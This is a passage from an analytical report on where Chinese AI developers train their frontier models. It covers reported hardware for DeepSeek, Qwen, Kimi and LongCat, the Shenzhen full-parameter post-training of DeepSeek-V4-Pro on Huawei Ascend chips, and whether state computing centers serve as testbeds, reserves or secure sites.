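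LineShine's ability to train a frontier model depends on whether better software can raise its measured training speed. At the 1.54 EFLOPS that the satellite-image team averaged, the arithmetic for training V4-Pro would take 71 days. But V4-Pro has about 250 times as many parameters as that team's model, so training it would involve far more traffic between LineShine's nodes. Nobody has shown that the software could handle that traffic.

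### Where developers trained the leading Chinese models

The public record of Chinese companies' training hardware is uneven because the companies have become less open about it, partly in response to American export controls and their own government's wish that they use Chinese chips.

| Model and developer | Training hardware |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | Ascends did some of the training; pretraining hardware undisclosed |
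| Qwen 3.8 Max, Alibaba | Undisclosed; not advertised as trained on Chinese chips |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Undisclosed; probably Nvidia |
| Recent GLM models, Zhipu | No reliable public information |
| Recent Doubao models, ByteDance | Undisclosed; in 2025 the company planned to keep its Nvidia chips for training |
| LongCat 2.0, Meituan | More than 50,000 Chinese accelerators |

DeepSeek's V4 is the most disputed case. Huawei announced that its systems would support the model, and Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training, but neither established which stage of training the chips had done. In pretraining, the model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then makes it better at particular tasks and at following instructions. Pretraining usually needs more computation in one tightly connected run, while much of post-training is generating and scoring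 answers, which many separate groups of chips can do in parallel.

In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had access to roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could plausibly serve the company's users and handle much of its post-training, but that this doesn't show DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, but couldn't complete a single successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia.

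The main evidence about Qwen and Kimi is that their developers have not advertised training them on Chinese chips. The technology news site 快科技 noted in September 2026 that Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 had never been promoted that way (快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026)). A company that had trained such a model on Chinese chips would have a strong political and commercial reason to say so. Cunningham also thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

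Some of that hardware is probably abroad. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at a Shanghai conference, that Chinese frontier training relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies reach through partners outside China. They don't name the companies, so their report is better evidence about the industry than about any one model.

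Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent had said they would use Huawei's chips mainly to run finished models. There is no sign that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or ByteDance pretrained a current flagship model on a machine belonging to a state laboratory or a national supercomputing center.

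DeepSeek does intend to move to Ascend. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) predicted that it would rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, because it can't buy enough compute elsewhere. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its own data center in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). At around 500 TFLOPS each, 160,000 chips would have a 16-bit peak of 80,000P, eight times that of the running part of Cloud Brain III. They count only as planned capacity, but the plan suggests that DeepSeek doesn't expect to depend on a state laboratory's machine.

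### Training on Ascend and other Chinese chips

Meituan, a food-delivery company, has reported the largest training run on Chinese chips. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to return to an earlier version of the model. It hasn't disclosed who made the chips, how long the run took or what utilization it achieved.

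Cunningham infers that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, because Meituan said they had less memory than an 80GB H800, and a 910B has 64GB. He rules out the 910C because it has 128GB. The chips could still be 910Cs, though, since a 910C consists of two chips in one package, and engineers sometimes count each half as a separate processor with 64GB. Either way, at 376 TFLOPS per 910B or per half of a 910C, 50,000 processors have a peak of 18,800P, which is more than even the complete Cloud Brain III will have.

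If Meituan's account is accurate, the LongCat run is good evidence that Chinese chips can pretrain a very large model. In outside tests, though, LongCat performed at around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

The best-documented work on Ascends is smaller. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had completed full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Full-parameter post-training can adjust all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters. Many users of large models adjust only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory.

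Tom's Hardware described the team as led by Huawei, which probably overstates the company's role. The Shenzhen government's announcement, carried by Sina Finance, first names a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (深圳河套学院), which worked with Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Huawei. The institute's AI Training Platform Team also wrote the technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (AI Training Platform Team, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026). Huawei's part was clearly important, since it made the chips and supplied engineers.

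The team raised utilization from 11.67 percent to 34.22 percent. At the start, the chips spent 52 percent of their working time on communication, mostly combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers. Sending tokens to experts took less than 15 percent of the communication time because the fast links within Huawei's supernodes handled it well. This is encouraging for Cloud Brain III, which also uses supernodes.

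The engineers then made several kinds of changes:

- They divided each attention layer among fewer processors, so that the processors had fewer partial results to combine.
- They kept the optimizer's data, which training uses to work out each correction, in the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it in pieces while the chips worked on other pieces. This freed memory on the accelerators.
- They merged small operations. One training step had consisted of more than 206,000 separate calculations, and 58 percent of these took less than 20 microseconds, so the chips wasted much of their time starting calculations and moving data.
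- They built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest routines. The worst was part of DeepSeek's attention method, which alone took more time than the ordinary matrix multiplications.

The team used this setup to train V4-Pro further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. The work produced both a speed record and a better specialist model, unlike the work on BaGuaLu or on the largest force models on LineShine.

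But the amount of training was small. 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) gives more than 1,500 steps, a final speed of 27 seconds per step and a utilization of 34.9 percent. If 1,000 cards worked at that speed throughout, the total was

$$1{,}000 \times 752 \times 10^{12} \times 0.349 \times 27 \times 1{,}500 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

or about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. The article describes several days of continuous training, but 1,500 steps would take only 11 hours at the final speed and about 34 hours at the initial one. Running for a day or two without a failure on 1,000 cards is far easier than running for two months on 12,800.

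Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but still struggle with training. The Shenzhen result narrows that gap for post-training but provides little evidence about pretraining.

#### Who owned the chips

The team's chips probably belonged to 深智城, a smart-city company owned by the city of Shenzhen, or to one of its suppliers. The project relied on 深智城's AI computing platform, according to Lin (2026) in *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*. None of the reports names the chips' legal owner.

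The platform may have used the city's large 910C cluster. Digital Today reports that the cluster's first phase, of 3,000P, opened in 2025 and was fully booked. A phase of that size would have had nearly 4,000 cards. But no source connects the cluster to the DeepSeek project, and China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* places the work in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. Both accounts could be true if the city's platform rented capacity from a data center there. The city's role is better supported, since the Shenzhen government itself named the platform.

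None of these accounts mentions Peng Cheng Laboratory or the Shenzhen supercomputing center. Cloud Brain III hadn't opened yet, and Cloud Brain II's chips were too old for a model like V4-Pro. So an institute in the same city did the most advanced public work on Ascend training without using either organization's machines.

### Marginal machines, or testbeds, reserves and secure sites

On the evidence so far, the laboratories' and centers' machines matter little to frontier AI. The companies that build the leading models have larger clusters and reasons to keep control of them. Even these companies' shift to Chinese chips is happening mostly in data centers they own or rent.

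Money and chips may not be the laboratories' main problem. Anthropic's statement suggests that developers can make very strong models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Cloud Brain III could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven months of uninterrupted work. DeepSeek made a very strong model with far fewer in 2024. A laboratory with 10,000P and a team as good as DeepSeek's could probably build a competitive model, although it would have less room for failed experiments. Peng Cheng Laboratory had enough compute to train a useful model in 2023, when it trained Pengcheng Mind, but that model had little influence.

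Another argument for the machines is that they are useful as testbeds for chips, even if they don't train frontier models. Cloud Brain II was a testbed for Huawei's Ascend chips when few others would use them. The argument is weaker for Cloud Brain III, because Huawei now has many large customers that can find faults in its chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, which will probably help other developers more than another laboratory cluster would. Zhengzhou may be a more useful testbed now, because fewer developers have experience with its network and chips.

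The Shenzhen project also had the aims of a testbed. Lin describes it as a way to train young engineers, develop foundation models and strengthen the market for Chinese hardware. These aims are worthwhile for a public machine, and a team can pursue them with 1,000 cards.

A reserve would matter if companies lost access to foreign compute. The laboratories and centers could replace only 3 to 4 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers rent abroad, or 8 to 9 percent with Zhengzhou. This would do little for the industry as a whole, but it could keep one or two priority projects going. The government would first have to move other users off the machines.

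Telecom operators can probably provide such a reserve more quickly. China Telecom's cluster in Shaoguan, with 11,520 Ascend cards, is nearly as fast as the running part of Cloud Brain III. It went from construction to operation in 90 days, according to IT之家's *开启“算力自主”，粤港澳大湾区国产智算超万卡集群发布* (2026), and cost 5.5 billion yuan (about $800 million). China News Service's *大湾区首个昇腾万卡智算集群在广东韶关上线* (2026) lists the cluster's purposes as including training large models, supporting government services and providing a security backup for the province's computing. This is explicit evidence that officials want reserve capacity, but they have put it in a telecom operator's data center.

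The argument about secure sites is more convincing, because state work rarely needs frontier pretraining. An agency with sensitive data could take an open model such as V4-Pro, train it further on a machine that only cleared staff can use, and run it there. The Shenzhen project did similar training in a day or two, with about 8 percent of the number of cards that are probably in the running part of Cloud Brain III. For this purpose, control over the building, the staff and the supply of chips matters more than having the largest cluster.

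The public service at Zhengzhou already supports civilian use of V4-Pro. Since August 2026, research institutes, start-ups and individual developers have been able to run and adapt the model on the supercomputing internet, which also carries more than 1,700 other open models, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版+Harness上线国家超算互联网*. A node with so many outside users would be an odd choice for secret work unless its operators kept part of it separate.

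There is little direct evidence of sensitive AI work on any of these machines. Neither the US accusations against several of their owners nor Peng Cheng Laboratory's cyber range shows what has run on the machines. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as now partly state-owned, so the government could seek help from a leading developer instead of training a frontier model at one of its own laboratories.
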